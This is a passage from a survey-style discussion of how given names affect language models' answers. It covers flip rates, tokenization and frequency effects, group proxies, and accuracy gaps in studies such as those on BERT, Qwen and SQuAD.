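| Always picks the name that comes first in the alphabet | 50% | 100% |

A test needs both flip rate and accuracy, because flip rate alone can't distinguish the first model from the second and accuracy alone can't distinguish the last three from each other. It also needs the right answers balanced between the slots. If 20 of the 26 templates had the answer in slot 1, the model that always picks slot 1 would score 77 percent and look fairly competent.

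Accuracy also limits how often a model can flip. Every flipped pair includes a wrong answer, so if the model always names one of the two people, the flip rate can be at most twice the error rate. A newer model may therefore flip less often because it makes fewer mistakes, even if names cause as large a share of them.

### Luck at the top of a ranking

Studies of names often list the ones that affected a model most. The effects measured for these names tend to be larger than their true effects, because a name can reach the top of the list partly by luck.

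If 100 names all have the same true flip rate of 10 percent and each is tested 26 times, they will average 2.6 flips, but some will have more by chance. There is about a 70 percent chance that the top name will have at least seven flips, a rate of 27 percent or more. An experimenter who saw only the ranking might look for something special about that name, but its expected rate in a new test would still be 10 percent.

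The imaginary test is a useful comparison for Shwartz and colleagues' results from RoBERTa-large, where the average flip rate was 9.8 percent. Emily had the second-highest rate, 19.6 percent, which luck could easily produce in the imaginary test. Luck is a less likely explanation for Hillary's 34.6 percent, since the chance that any of the 100 names would reach that rate in the imaginary test is only about 6 percent. The comparison is rough because the real experiment could test a name with several partners in each template, which reduces the role of luck, but most of the flips came from a few templates, which increases it.

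A name that ranks high in several models is better evidence than one that ranks high in only one. Meghan was among the five most affected names in three of the four SQuAD models in the earlier comparison, and had the highest flip rate in RoBERTa-base, at 36.8 percent. But all the models received the same templates, so an oddity in one template could have raised Meghan's rate in each model. One safeguard is to choose the most affected names using half of the templates and measure their flip rates on the other half.

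The hiring experiment had the same problem. Employers called back 15.9 percent of applicants named Brad and 5.9 percent of those named Todd, but each man's name appeared on only about 70 CVs. Bertrand and Mullainathan warned that chance alone could produce such differences. They tested for differences between names within each group and found reliable ones only among the Black women's names, where callback rates ranged from 2.2 percent for Aisha to 9.6 percent for Ebony.

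### From names to groups

Comparing groups of names instead of single names reduces the role of luck, but it requires a rule for assigning names to groups. For their test of whether BERT's vectors contain gender and race, An and colleagues used voter records in which people state their own race or ethnicity. They counted a name as African American or European American if at least 90 percent of its bearers gave that answer. They used lower thresholds for Hispanic names (80 percent) and Asian names (70 percent) because they wanted about 80 names for each combination of group and gender. They left out names with fewer than 200 bearers. In their later study, An and Rudinger required only a majority.

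Under a 70 percent threshold, up to three in ten people with an "Asian" name may not be Asian. The threshold also excludes many people who belong to the group. A Black man called Michael has a name that is also common among White men, so his name would not appear in a test of distinctively Black names. The results therefore apply to people with distinctive names and may not apply to the whole group.

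An and Rudinger could not include American Indians or Alaska Natives, because no name in their data belonged mostly to people from those groups. The study's gender labels came from US records of the sex assigned to babies at birth, so it could not cover non-binary people or names people chose for themselves later. The racial categories come from the US census and may mean little in other countries.

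Birth records can also differ from what readers infer from a name. Bertrand and Mullainathan had 30 people judge each candidate name and dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not recognise them as Black names, even though they were distinctively Black in the birth records. Crabtree and colleagues recommend such pretests as standard practice. For a language model, the equivalent is to check that the model itself links the name to the group.

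### The case against names as proxies

Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, object more fundamentally to using names as proxies for gender or race. They argue that nobody can know how often people's identities are wrongly inferred from their names without asking them, and that results from one population do not transfer to another. Leaving out ambiguous names doesn't help, because it changes who is in the study.

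Error rates also differ between groups. Gautam and colleagues cite a study that compared the labels from name-based classifiers with how nearly 20,000 social science authors identified themselves. The classifiers mislabelled fewer than 10 percent of those who identified as White, Chinese or Korean, but 55 to 75 percent of those who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African. For non-binary people, the error rate is almost always 100 percent because most classifiers offer only two genders.

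They accept research into what a model associates with a name, including whether it links Marius with "he". They call it "marginally acceptable" to draw conclusions about gender bias from imaginary people whom the researcher assumes to be women. This harms no individual, but it reinforces the idea that names reveal identity. They reject any inference of real people's identities from their names.

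Most name swaps on question-answering models fall into the first two categories, so the critique does not rule them out. A defender can also point out that the basic finding requires no assumption about identity. If a model chooses "violent" more often for Nichelle than for Nancy, it treats the two names differently, and this may affect anyone called Nichelle, whatever her race. An and Rudinger acknowledge that a person may not identify as most people with the same name do, but consider their results valuable because the statistical link between names and groups is strong.

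Some labelling mistakes would make a test understate the difference between groups. If a model is 10 points less accurate for names it links to a group, but one in five names on that group's list does not signal the group to the model, the measured gap would be 8 points. The test may not understate the difference if the mislabelled names share another trait, such as being rare, that also changes the model's answers.

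The critique is strongest against generalizing from names to people. A result for 25 distinctive names does not show how a model treats Black women in general, many of whom have other names. Some names are also far more common than others. Gautam and colleagues cite a study of a century of Israeli population records in which fewer than 3 percent of the names belonged to 91 percent of the people. A test that weights every name equally could show a large average effect that hardly anyone would experience, or miss one that affects most of the population.

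### What a sound test needs

A large number of questions can't make up for a small number of names. Suppose that accuracy varies between names in the same group with a standard deviation of 5 points, for reasons unrelated to the group. With *n* names in each of two groups, the gap between the group averages has a standard error of at least

5 × √(2/n)

The standard error in the gap due to the choice of names is 2.2 points with 10 names per group and 1 point with 50. Asking more questions about the same 10 names would not reduce it below 2.2, so a gap of 3 points could easily be due to which names the experimenter picked.

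Uncertainty calculations therefore have to treat names as a sample. An and colleagues do this with a permutation test, which shuffles the names between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ more than the real ones. With three names in each group, there are only 20 ways to divide them. Two of these produce a gap as large as a perfect separation, so even the clearest possible result would have a 10 percent probability of arising by chance. With 25 names in each group, there are over 100 trillion ways. In a related check, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that the racial gap in callbacks remained significant when they allowed for similar callbacks to CVs with the same first name.

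Templates are a sample too, so if five of 26 templates produce most of the flips, a different set of 26 could give a very different average. One way to estimate how much the result varies is to recalculate it thousands of times, each time drawing both the names and the templates at random from the original lists, with repeats allowed. Results for individual templates are also worth publishing, because an average can hide effects in opposite directions. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, men and women received equal numbers of responses on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

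The experimenter should present every pair of names in both orders, as in the UnQover tests, and balance the right answers between the two positions. A chat model that chooses its words partly at random can also give different answers to the same question, so the experimenter should repeat identical questions to see how often this happens. Even with these controls, a test would show only that a model treats two sets of names differently. To attribute the difference to the social group, the experimenter must also match the names for other properties, such as how common they are and how many tokens they have.

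## Whether the model responds to the group or to the spelling

A name's group, its rarity and its token count tend to vary together, so separating their effects requires changing one while holding the others fixed.

An and Rudinger found that, in BERT, the group and the token count each mattered when the other was held fixed. Nayeem and Rafiei found differences between single-token and split names inside newer models, though mostly in one of the three models they studied most closely. Neither study controlled for how often each name occurred in the training text, so the apparent effect of token count could be an effect of frequency.

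### How token count differs between groups

BERT keeps White names and men's names whole more often than the others among An and Rudinger's 5,748 names. RoBERTa and GPT-2 also keep many Asian names whole. An and Rudinger suggest this is because those names are short, averaging 4.4 letters, compared with about 6.5 for Black names and 6.4 for Hispanic names.

Nayeem and Rafiei studied 12 tokenizers, including those of GPT-4, GPT-5 and several recent open-weight models. To compare groups, they selected 7,469 names that were each shared by at least 100 people in Florida and strongly linked to one group and one gender. The table shows the percentage of these names that are a single token in at least one tokenizer.

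| Group | Women's names | Men's names |
|---|---|---|
| White | 35.1% | 64.8% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 35.6% | 57.3% |
| Hispanic | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| Black | 12.1% | 25.2% |

The figure for both genders combined is 47.2 percent for White names and 17.6 percent for Black names. Only about 12 of the 879 Black women's names are single tokens in all 12 tokenizers.

The counts are generous because they include a name if any of eight ways of writing it is a single token, including in lower case or without a space before it. For Qwen3-32B, this gives 8,716 of the 497,583 names on the full list, but only 5,059 when the name is capitalized and follows a space, as it does in most sentences. The 12 models also use only eight different tokenizers. But in every tokenizer, White names had higher single-token rates than Black and Hispanic names, and men's names had higher rates than women's.

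Short names with many bearers are more likely to be single tokens, which might explain the gaps. Nayeem and Rafiei therefore estimated the effect of each property with the others held constant, and expressed the results as odds ratios. If a proportion *p* of names are single tokens, the odds are

odds = p / (1 − p)

The odds are 0.472/0.528, or 0.89, for White names and 0.176/0.824, or 0.21, for Black names. Dividing the odds for Black names by the odds for White names gives an unadjusted odds ratio of 0.24, where 1 would mean no difference. The other unadjusted ratios in the table also follow from the published percentages.

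| Comparison | Unadjusted odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Black names relative to White names | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Hispanic names relative to White names | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Asian names relative to White names | 0.97 | 1.55 |
| Men's names relative to women's names | 2.87 | 3.36 |

If half of the White names with a certain length and number of bearers are single tokens, the adjusted ratio of 0.42 implies that about 30 percent of comparable Black names are too. If half of the women's names are single tokens, the ratio of 3.36 implies that about 77 percent of comparable men's names are. The adjustment shrinks the gap between Black and White names without removing it, and slightly widens the gap between women's and men's names.

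The remaining gaps may still be due to frequency. A tokenizer's vocabulary comes from text, whereas the adjustment used the number of people in Florida with each name. If books and websites mention men more often than women, a man's name will appear in text more often than a woman's name that is equally common in Florida, so it will be more likely to get its own token.

### Recovering a name's group from the model's errors

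To test whether BERT's answers depend on the group when token count is the same, An and Rudinger chose 686 of their names, with up to 30 for each combination of race or ethnicity, gender and token count (one, two or three). They placed each name in 50 situations from Social IQa and calculated its success rates, which measure how often wrong answers containing a certain word mislead the model. Each name had 736 success rates, one per word, which together describe the model's pattern of errors with that name.

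Their membership test checks whether this pattern reveals a name's group. To compare two groups, they draw three names at random from each and average those names' lists to get a centre for each group. They then assign every name in both groups to the closer centre and calculate the share assigned correctly.

In an invented example with only two words, "violent" and "quiet", group A's centre has success rates of 4 and 3 percent, and group B's has 2 and 5 percent. A name with rates of 3.5 and 3.2 percent is about 0.5 points from A's centre and 2.3 points from B's, so the test assigns it to group A.

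If the model made the same errors with both groups, the accuracy would be about 0.5. It would be a little higher because the six names that define the centres are also tested, and they tend to be close to their own centre. With 30 names in each group, the accuracy would be 0.55 if those six were always classified correctly and the other 54 were classified correctly half the time.

An and Rudinger used a permutation check to test whether chance could explain the result. They mixed the names from both groups, divided them at random into two new groups of the same sizes, and ran the test again. They repeated this 10,000 times. If hardly any random divisions produce a higher accuracy than the real one, the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

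In BERT, the test separated most pairs of groups with an accuracy close to 1.0, and in nearly all comparisons fewer than one random division in 1,000 did better. For example, it perfectly separated the single-token names of Black women from those of White women. Token count and gender are the same in both groups, so neither can explain the difference. BERT also treated names from the same group differently when their token counts differed, as with Black women's names of one and three tokens.

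These results make it less likely that BERT treats unfamiliar names alike, which was one possible reading of the original *SODAPOP* study. Automatic clustering in that study barely separated African American women's names from men's, with an accuracy of 0.58. In the controlled membership test, gender mattered in most comparisons between names with the same token count. Clustering may have missed the effect of gender because it separates names by their largest difference, which could have been token count. However, the two tests are not equivalent, because only the membership test starts from known groups.

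The clearest exception was among Asian names, where the test could not distinguish men's single-token names from women's. Many short Asian names written in the Latin alphabet are used for both genders or are also surnames, so BERT may have had little information about gender to learn from. An and Rudinger did not test this explanation.

As in the original study, many tiny differences can produce a clear separation, so an accuracy of 1.0 does not mean that the model treats two groups very differently. If race and token count both give accuracies near 1.0, the test also can't show which has the larger effect on the model's answers.

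RoBERTa and GPT-2 showed the same general pattern, but more weakly. An and Rudinger suggest that differences in tokenizers, training methods and training text may be responsible. They also had fewer names to test, because the tokenizer these two models share splits many names from some groups, leaving only eight suitable single-token names for Hispanic women and 12 for Black women.

The design's main weakness is that it does not control for name frequency. An and Rudinger counted how often 608 of the names occurred in Wikipedia and a collection of books, the sources of BERT's training text. Single-token names were more frequent on average, while names of two and three tokens were about equally rare. Comparing one-token with three-token names therefore also compares common names with rare ones. Single-token names can also differ greatly in frequency from one another, so rarity may explain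 part of the difference between Black and White single-token names.

### Single-token and split names inside newer models

Nayeem and Rafiei's method, NameTrace, measures what happens partway through a model's processing. They built 200 pairs of names, 25 for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. In each pair, one name is a single token in all three of their main models (Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B), and the other has two or three tokens in all three. They chose the pairs with the lowest mismatch scores:

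mismatch = |difference in log number of bearers| + 0.25 × |difference in length| + 1.5 × |difference in racial share| + 1.5 × |difference in gender share| + 0.25 if the first letters differ

The racial share is the proportion of a name's bearers who belong to the group. Including it makes the method less likely to pair a name whose bearers are 95 percent Black with one whose bearers are 66 percent Black.

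Each prompt describes a candidate for a fellowship, a job interview, urgent medical evaluation or a loan, and asks for one adjective to describe that person. At an intermediate layer, the researchers calculate the probabilities of a short list of adjectives and combine them into a score:

score = Σ P(adjective) × weight

For the fellowship, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. Moving two percentage points of probability from "promising" to "excellent" raises the score by 0.02 × (5.00 − 0.94), or about 0.08. In the medical task, "worried" has a positive weight and "healthy" a negative one, so a higher score means greater concern.

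Nayeem and Rafiei used half of the pairs to choose the adjectives and the layer for each model, and the other half to measure the gap between single-token and split names. A positive figure in the table means the single-token names had the higher score.

| Measurement | Fellowship | Job interview | Medical evaluation | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.366 | 0.200 | 0.170 | 0.154 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
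| Ministral 3B | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.004 | −0.003 |
| Average of the three | 0.131 | 0.072 | 0.059 | 0.051 |
| Average at the output | −0.027 | −0.100 | −0.213 | 0.081 |

Qwen accounts for more than nine-tenths of each average in the fourth row. Llama's gaps are positive but tiny, and Ministral's are close to zero.

A few odd names probably didn't cause the pattern. The average gaps in the first half of the pairs predicted those in the second half well, and the average gap was positive for all eight combinations of group and gender. This is fairly good evidence that Qwen represents single-token and split names differently even when they come from the same group.

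But the size and direction of the gap depend heavily on how the researchers measure it. In a wider comparison of eight models, they examined Qwen3-4B at layer 30 instead of layer 18 and used adjectives that were single tokens in all eight. The medical gap rose from 0.170 to 0.984, and the loan gap fell from 0.154 to −0.070. Further training can also change the result, even when the tokenizer stays the same. The medical gap was 1.539 in a version of Qwen3-4B with only pretraining and −0.056 in a version with later training, with the layer chosen separately for each version.

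The gaps inside a model also predict its output poorly, as the last row of the table shows. In the medical task, the reversed gap at the output was over three times as large as the gap at the intermediate layer.

Nayeem and Rafiei also tested whether changing the internal signal would change a later choice. They found the direction in the model's vectors that separates adjectives such as "competent" from their opposites. They shifted the vector for a single-token name along this direction and the vector for its split partner the opposite way, then had the model choose between the two candidates, whose files were identical. Reversing the shifts changed the probability of choosing the single-token name by 0.153 in Qwen, 0.155 in Llama and 0.094 in Ministral. The probability changed as expected for all 200 pairs in Qwen and Llama, and for 195 in Ministral. In Qwen and Llama, the effect was larger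 than with random or unrelated directions.

This shows that the models use the signal when they choose, but not that splitting a name into tokens changes the choice. The intervention directly changed how competent a name seemed without changing its token count, so it would probably work on two single-token names as well.

The study also cannot show that a split name makes a model misread a passage, because the two candidates have identical files and neither choice is correct. NameTrace compares names only within a group, so unlike An and Rudinger's test, it cannot show whether the group matters once token count is fixed.

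### How often a name occurred in training

How often a name appears could explain both studies' findings on token count. Tokenizers tend to give common names their own tokens, and models have more opportunities to learn about those names.

Jeoung and colleagues held gender fixed and compared common names with rare ones. After fine-tuning, the rarest men's names changed the consistency of BERT's answers by 2.7 percent and of GPT-2's by 1.7 percent. For women's names, the effect was not significant in either model. But rare names such as Andrine and Windfield are also split into several tokens, so this comparison varies frequency without holding token count fixed, which is the opposite of the problem in An and Rudinger's comparison.

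Research on machine translation shows that an apparent effect of token count can disappear when word frequency is taken into account. In *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023) studied job titles that differ by gender, such as the Spanish "doctora" for a female doctor. Feminine forms tended to have more tokens. In German, Spanish and Hebrew, the model also tended to translate the form with fewer tokens more accurately, with correlations of about −0.4 when the researchers compared stereotypical and non-stereotypical forms. After they controlled for how often each word occurred in a sample of the training text, token count had no significant relationship with accuracy in any of the three languages.

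Results for names may differ from those for job titles. The test also used 45 to 67 word pairs per language, so it could have missed a small effect. Still, it is the kind of check that research on names lacks, and the result fits what Bhetwal and colleagues found about popularity and token count.

Other evidence suggests that having a single token can itself matter. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) relied on how many tokenizers build their vocabularies, adding one item at a time and stopping at a fixed size, such as 32,000. Items just before and after the cutoff are about equally frequent, but only those before it become tokens. A sudden drop at the cutoff in the probability a model assigns to these items is therefore probably due to the missing token.

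They trained their own models to measure this drop. Having its own token made a string about 17 times more probable in a small model with 57 million parameters (adjustable values), and about 2.7 times more probable in a model with 850 million. These figures are for strings in general and measure how readily a model predicts them in ordinary text. The effect on answers could be much smaller, because the passage has already supplied the name. Researchers could use the same method on names close to the cutoff, but they would need to know which strings the tokenizer would have added next if its vocabulary had been larger, and developers of open models usually don't publish that list.

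The same name can also be split into tokens in different ways. "Nancy" can be one token or two, "N" and "ancy", while the group it is associated with and its frequency in training stay the same. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly split all the text in 20 benchmarks into smaller tokens than usual. Qwen2.5-7B kept 93.4 percent of its normal performance on average, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7 percent and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1 percent.

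On DROP, a reading comprehension test, Qwen and Llama lost less than one percentage point. This suggests that splitting one name in a passage should rarely stop these models from understanding it. But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, Llama's score fell from 86.2 to 67.0. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) uses the same approach. According to its title, the damage varies by language, so results for English may not apply to other languages.

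Zheng and colleagues did not test names separately. Their random splits were also unfamiliar to the models, whereas a model that always receives "Nichelle" in the same pieces has had some training on them. Randomly splitting familiar names and comparing the answers for each name with and without the split would test the effect of token count more directly than either study of names did.

### Why the cause matters for remedies

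If token count causes the difference, a developer could give more names their own tokens. This would do little about a stereotype, because a model can associate a group with one token as easily as with several. If frequency causes the difference, the model needs more training text containing the rare names, and new tokens would not help much without it.

Eluz and colleagues compared two of these remedies for job titles. They fine-tuned only the models' token vectors, using sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine forms. This narrowed the accuracy gap between genders, but in German and Spanish it widened the gap between stereotypical and non-stereotypical forms. Also adding the job titles to the vocabulary brought only a slight further improvement for German and made the translations worse. For Hebrew, it worsened both the bias and the translations. The experiment gives little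 reason to expect new tokens alone to solve the problem for names.

An and Rudinger point out that even if token count were the main cause, the unfairness to particular groups would remain. In Nayeem and Rafiei's sample, all 12 tokenizers split about 88 percent of Black women's names and 35 percent of White men's names. A hypothetical model could be 4 percentage points less accurate with split names, whatever group they suggest. If its tokenizer split the same shares, its average accuracy would be about 2 points lower for the Black women's names than for the White men's names, even though it had no stereotype about Black women.

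Nayeem and Rafiei recommend balancing lists of test names by token count or reporting results separately for single-token and split names, which helps to identify the cause of a difference. But a test that used only single-token names would leave out most Black women's names and could miss much of the disadvantage these women face. To measure the full difference between groups, researchers also need lists in which names are split as often as they are in ordinary use.

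## Whether some groups' names get less accurate answers

To find out whether a group gets worse answers, researchers have to compare how often the model is right for each group, because changing a name can change the answer without making it less accurate.

Many of these comparisons found little or no difference, but some found large ones. For example, one older model scored almost 10 percentage points lower on quiz questions when the people in the answers had Chinese names instead of US names.

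### Questions about real women and men

In *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy* (2021), Gor, Webster and Boyd-Graber looked for gaps in accuracy between groups in four existing sets of questions and found few. The sets were SQuAD, TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and questions from Quizbowl, an academic quiz competition. For each set, they tested one of the best systems of the time, all built on BERT. They used a Google program to link the people in each example to Wikidata, a public database, which gave each person's gender, nationality and profession.

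They then tested whether accuracy was related to each of the three characteristics in each of the four sets. Accuracy was not significantly related to nationality in any set. It was significantly related to profession in every set except SQuAD, and to gender only in Natural Questions, where the results were as follows.

| People in the example | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 433 | 177 | 71.0% |
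| Women | 161 | 35 | 82.1% |
| Both | 9 | 29 | 23.7% |

The chi-square test compares each count with the count to expect if gender made no difference:

χ² = Σ (actual − expected)² / expected

The χ² for the whole table is 53.55, a value that would almost never occur by chance. But the 38 examples in the last row contribute about 42 of the 53.55, so most of this result comes from questions that involve both a woman and a man.

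The comparison between men and women needs only the first two rows. The system answered 594 of these 806 questions correctly, or 73.7 percent. At that rate, it would have been right on about 449.6 questions about men and 144.4 about women. The actual counts differ from these by about 16.6, and so do the counts of wrong answers. This gives

χ² = 16.55² × (1/449.55 + 1/160.45 + 1/144.45 + 1/51.55) ≈ 9.5

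Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 500 times, so the gap is probably not luck. However, it favours women by 11 points.

### Why the women's lead disappears

Women and men in Natural Questions are famous for different things, so the questions about them may differ in difficulty. To account for this, Gor and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how each property of a question changes the odds of a right answer while the others stay the same.

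For Natural Questions, the coefficient for science and technology was −0.715, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^−0.715, or about 0.49. If the system answers 75 percent of some type of question correctly (odds of 3 to 1), it would answer about 59 percent of otherwise similar questions about scientists correctly (odds of about 1.5 to 1). The evidence for this coefficient is borderline (p = 0.067). Questions that began with "who" had about twice the odds of a correct answer, and questions involving two people had about half the odds of those involving one.

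Once the regression included these properties, being a man or a woman had no significant effect. Questions about both nearly always involve several people, which helps explain their low score. Gor and colleagues attribute the women's lead partly to profession, because many of the women in Natural Questions are entertainers and the system did well on questions about entertainers.

They also warn that the same overlap could hide a bias against women. The invented figures below show how this might happen.

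| | Entertainers | Scientists | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 270 of 300 (90%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 450 of 600 (75%) |
| Women | 153 of 180 (85%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 164 of 200 (82%) |

This imaginary system is 5 points less accurate for women in both professions, but 7 points more accurate for women overall, because nearly all the women are entertainers. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A regression can correct for it only if the data contain enough women scientists. Gor and colleagues say they could conclude little about women scientists from Natural Questions.

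There is little data for other groups as well. Women appear in about 5 percent of the SQuAD test examples that mention a person, or roughly 59 questions. If the system answers 80 percent of them correctly, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 points. In Quizbowl, accuracy was 87.5 percent for questions about Irish people and 55.6 percent for questions about Dutch people. Despite this 32-point gap, nationality was not statistically significant, because a nationality group could have as few as 15 questions. Gor and colleagues therefore describe their result as "an absence of evidence rather than evidence of absence".

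The study also compares different questions about real people, so it cannot isolate the effect of a name. A model might do badly on Dutch writers because little of its training text discusses them, and it would do just as badly if they had English names. Gor and colleagues suggest swapping people in the questions as a next step.

### Common and rare names in the same questions

Jeoung and colleagues asked models the same Social IQa questions with different names, using the 200 most common and 200 rarest American names, and measured both accuracy and consistency. After fine-tuning, the number of errors differed by less than 1 percent between common and rare names in GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, and none of the differences was significant. The models had seen few rare names in fine-tuning, as the most common tenth of American names made up 97 percent of all given names in the training questions.

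But rare names still made the answers less consistent. To measure this, Jeoung and colleagues put many names into the same question and calculated an agreement score. If N is the number of names and n_j is the number for which the model chose answer *j*, the score is

agreement = Σ_j n_j(n_j − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Suppose the model chooses answer (a) for nine names out of ten and answer (b) for the tenth. The score is (9 × 8 + 1 × 0)/(10 × 9) = 72/90, or 0.8. This is the chance that two different names picked at random get the same answer. The score is 0.8 whether the nine matching answers are right or wrong.

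Accuracy and agreement can therefore differ completely. The invented example below puts ten common and ten rare names into the same two questions, and all wrong answers to a question are identical.

| Names | Question 1 | Question 2 | Accuracy | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10 right | 10 wrong | 50% | 1.00 |
| Rare | 5 right, 5 wrong | 5 right, 5 wrong | 50% | 0.44 |

Someone with a rare name is no worse off on average here, but which questions go wrong depends much more on the exact name.

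The real differences were far smaller. Jeoung and colleagues subtract the agreement for rare names from the agreement for common names and divide by the agreement for rare names, so a positive result means that the model was less consistent with rare names. The results were 0.022 for BERT, 0.013 for GPT-2 and 0.012 for RoBERTa. BERT's result would occur, for example, if two common names got the same answer 90 percent of the time and two rare names 88 percent of the time.

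The measure called accuracy in these results counts errors, so a positive figure means more errors with common names. By this formula, BERT made about 26 percent more errors with common names before fine-tuning. The layer that chooses the answer had not yet been trained, so its choices meant little, and the difference disappeared after fine-tuning.

### Names from other countries in quiz questions

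Rare American names are a poor substitute for names from other countries. Yan and colleagues also compared names from the United States, India and China with French and Arabic names, all written in the Latin alphabet, when they renamed people who were the answers to questions. The table gives exact-match scores for the three models on SearchQA and TriviaQA.

| Names | BERT, SearchQA | BERT, TriviaQA | RoBERTa, SearchQA | RoBERTa, TriviaQA | SpanBERT, SearchQA | SpanBERT, TriviaQA |
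|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 54.6 | 54.6 | 58.1 | 66.1 | 63.0 | 69.1 |
| French | 55.5 | 56.1 | 58.2 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 68.8 |
| Indian | 53.5 | 51.9 | 56.5 | 63.9 | 63.0 | 68.0 |
| Arabic | 53.3 | 48.8 | 56.3 | 61.8 | 62.8 | 66.2 |
| Chinese | 46.2 | 44.8 | 54.0 | 63.0 | 59.3 | 65.2 |

BERT scored 8.4 points lower with Chinese names than with US names on SearchQA and 9.8 points lower on TriviaQA, where the gap amounts to about 270 of the 2,747 questions about people. The other models' gaps on TriviaQA were 3.1 to 4.1 points. Even SpanBERT, which handles unfamiliar names best, scored nearly 4 points lower with Chinese names on both datasets.

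Scores were lower with Chinese names than with US names in all six comparisons. Since only the names changed, this is evidence that Chinese names reduce accuracy. The exact size of BERT's gap is uncertain because its scores with Chinese names varied considerably between training runs.

The cause could be that the models had seen few Chinese names or that the names clashed with the rest of the text. Gor and colleagues found that roughly 70 percent of the TriviaQA test examples that mention a person involve someone from Britain or the United States. A model that associates British novelists with British names would be less likely to choose a Chinese one. In passages about Chinese people, it might do better with Chinese names and worse with English ones. Yan and colleagues did not try this, so their test can't show whether the models are weaker with Chinese names in general or only when the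 names don't fit the passage.

The comparison also covers only the two datasets on which renaming greatly reduced performance even with US names. National origin might matter less on SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The replacements usually included surnames, so the gap doesn't reflect given names alone.

### African names and the "no answer" option

A later experiment on SQuAD showed that a small overall loss can hide a larger one. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Siro and Ajayi (2023) used the SQuAD 2.0 test questions, about half of which have no answer in the passage. They replaced the names of people, places, nationalities and organisations with African ones throughout the passage, question, answer and title.

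After the renaming, exact match fell by 3.9 points for the large version of DeBERTa, 3.5 for RoBERTa-large and 1.5 for BERT-large. Siro and Ajayi conclude that large models cope better than base versions. The large versions still scored higher than their base versions, but all three lost more points.

For BERT-large, they also reported answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

| Questions | Original names | African names | Change |
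|---|---|---|---|
| With an answer | 79.41 | 71.50 | −7.91 |
| Without an answer | 82.25 | 87.06 | +4.81 |
| All | 80.83 | 79.29 | −1.54 |

The renaming made BERT return "no answer" more often. That is correct when the passage doesn't contain the answer, so the score on those questions rose and offset much of the loss on answerable questions. The average loss was 1.5 points, but the loss on answerable questions was nearly 8. In a hand-checked sample that focused on the model's failures, BERT had wrongly returned "no answer" to 40 percent of the answerable questions, mostly when the question or answer contained a new name.

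How much of this loss is due to African personal names is less clear. In a partial check, Siro and Ajayi left one type of name unchanged at a time. BERT-large's overall score rose by 0.8 points when people's names were left unchanged and by 1.3 points when organisations' names were. The scores cover both answerable and unanswerable questions, so these gains may understate both effects.

Given names also played little part. Siro and Ajayi normally replaced people's names with second or third names, because many of the first names in their source were English. They also did not test a new set of American names for comparison, so some of the loss could come from renaming itself.

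Some renamed passages also stopped making sense. In the paper's example, a sentence about the Normans, who gave their name to Normandy in France, becomes one about the Aremu, who gave their name to Nairobi in Nigeria. The two names no longer resemble each other, and Nairobi is in Kenya. A model could reasonably be less confident about such a sentence even if it handled African names well.

### Recognising a given name

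The clearest gaps for given names alone come from a related task, finding people's names in text. In *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, Mishra, He and Belli (2020) put 123 given names into the same sentences, such as "Alya told Theo that Ryan could pay with cash", and counted how often each system they tested recognised the names as people.

CoreNLP, a widely used language toolkit from Stanford, recognised White women's names 97.2 percent of the time and Black women's names 79.4 percent of the time. For a system that used ELMo's vectors, which build up each word from its letters, the figures were 91.2 and 89.4 percent. The name list was short and the sentences were artificial, but every name appeared in the same sentences, so differences in the text can't explain the gaps.

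A question-answering system that first lists the people in a passage and then chooses among them can't return a name that the first step missed. Mishra and colleagues did not test BERT, which doesn't work this way, so their result is most relevant to systems that recognize names in a separate step.

### Why the findings differ

The amount of information in the passage probably explains much of the difference. Passages in Social IQa and SQuAD usually contain enough for the model to choose an answer whatever the name. Passages in TriviaQA and SearchQA do so less often, and when they don't, a Chinese name puts the model at a larger disadvantage.

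The studies also used different names. Jeoung and colleagues compared common and rare names from American records. Yan and colleagues likewise found no link between a name's popularity in those records and accuracy, and found a gap only when they used names from other countries and languages. A model may still treat a rare American name such as Windfield as English, whereas romanised Chinese names have different spelling patterns. This would explain why rarity had so little effect on accuracy in one test and origin had a larger effect in another.

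A group's average accuracy can also hide errors that depend on the question. Suppose a model is 5 points more accurate for women than for men when the right answer is the nurse, and 5 points less accurate when it is the doctor. If there are equal numbers of both questions, the model's average accuracy is the same for women and men, even though it is relying on a stereotype. BBQ can reveal such errors, but the studies in this section mostly compared averages, so those that found no gap between women and men don't contradict the studies that found stereotyped errors.

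### Accuracy in newer models

Studies since 2025 have tested much newer models, but several cannot isolate the effect of names. *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (2025) and *Lost in Cultural Translation* (2025) adapted school maths problems from GSM8K, a mostly American set, to other countries. In the second study, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3 Medium and Gemma 2 9B became substantially less accurate, while some other models lost little accuracy. But cultural adaptation can change much more than names. The first study also replaced places, currencies, foods and activities, any of which could make a problem harder.

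Ming, Shi and Hu (2026) compared accuracy for real people, as Gor and colleagues did. In *NameBERT*, they gave GPT-4o 1,041 factual questions whose answers are people's names, without an accompanying passage. It answered 33.6 percent correctly. Accuracy varied substantially with the origin of the name in the answer, and English names, the largest group, did not have the highest score.

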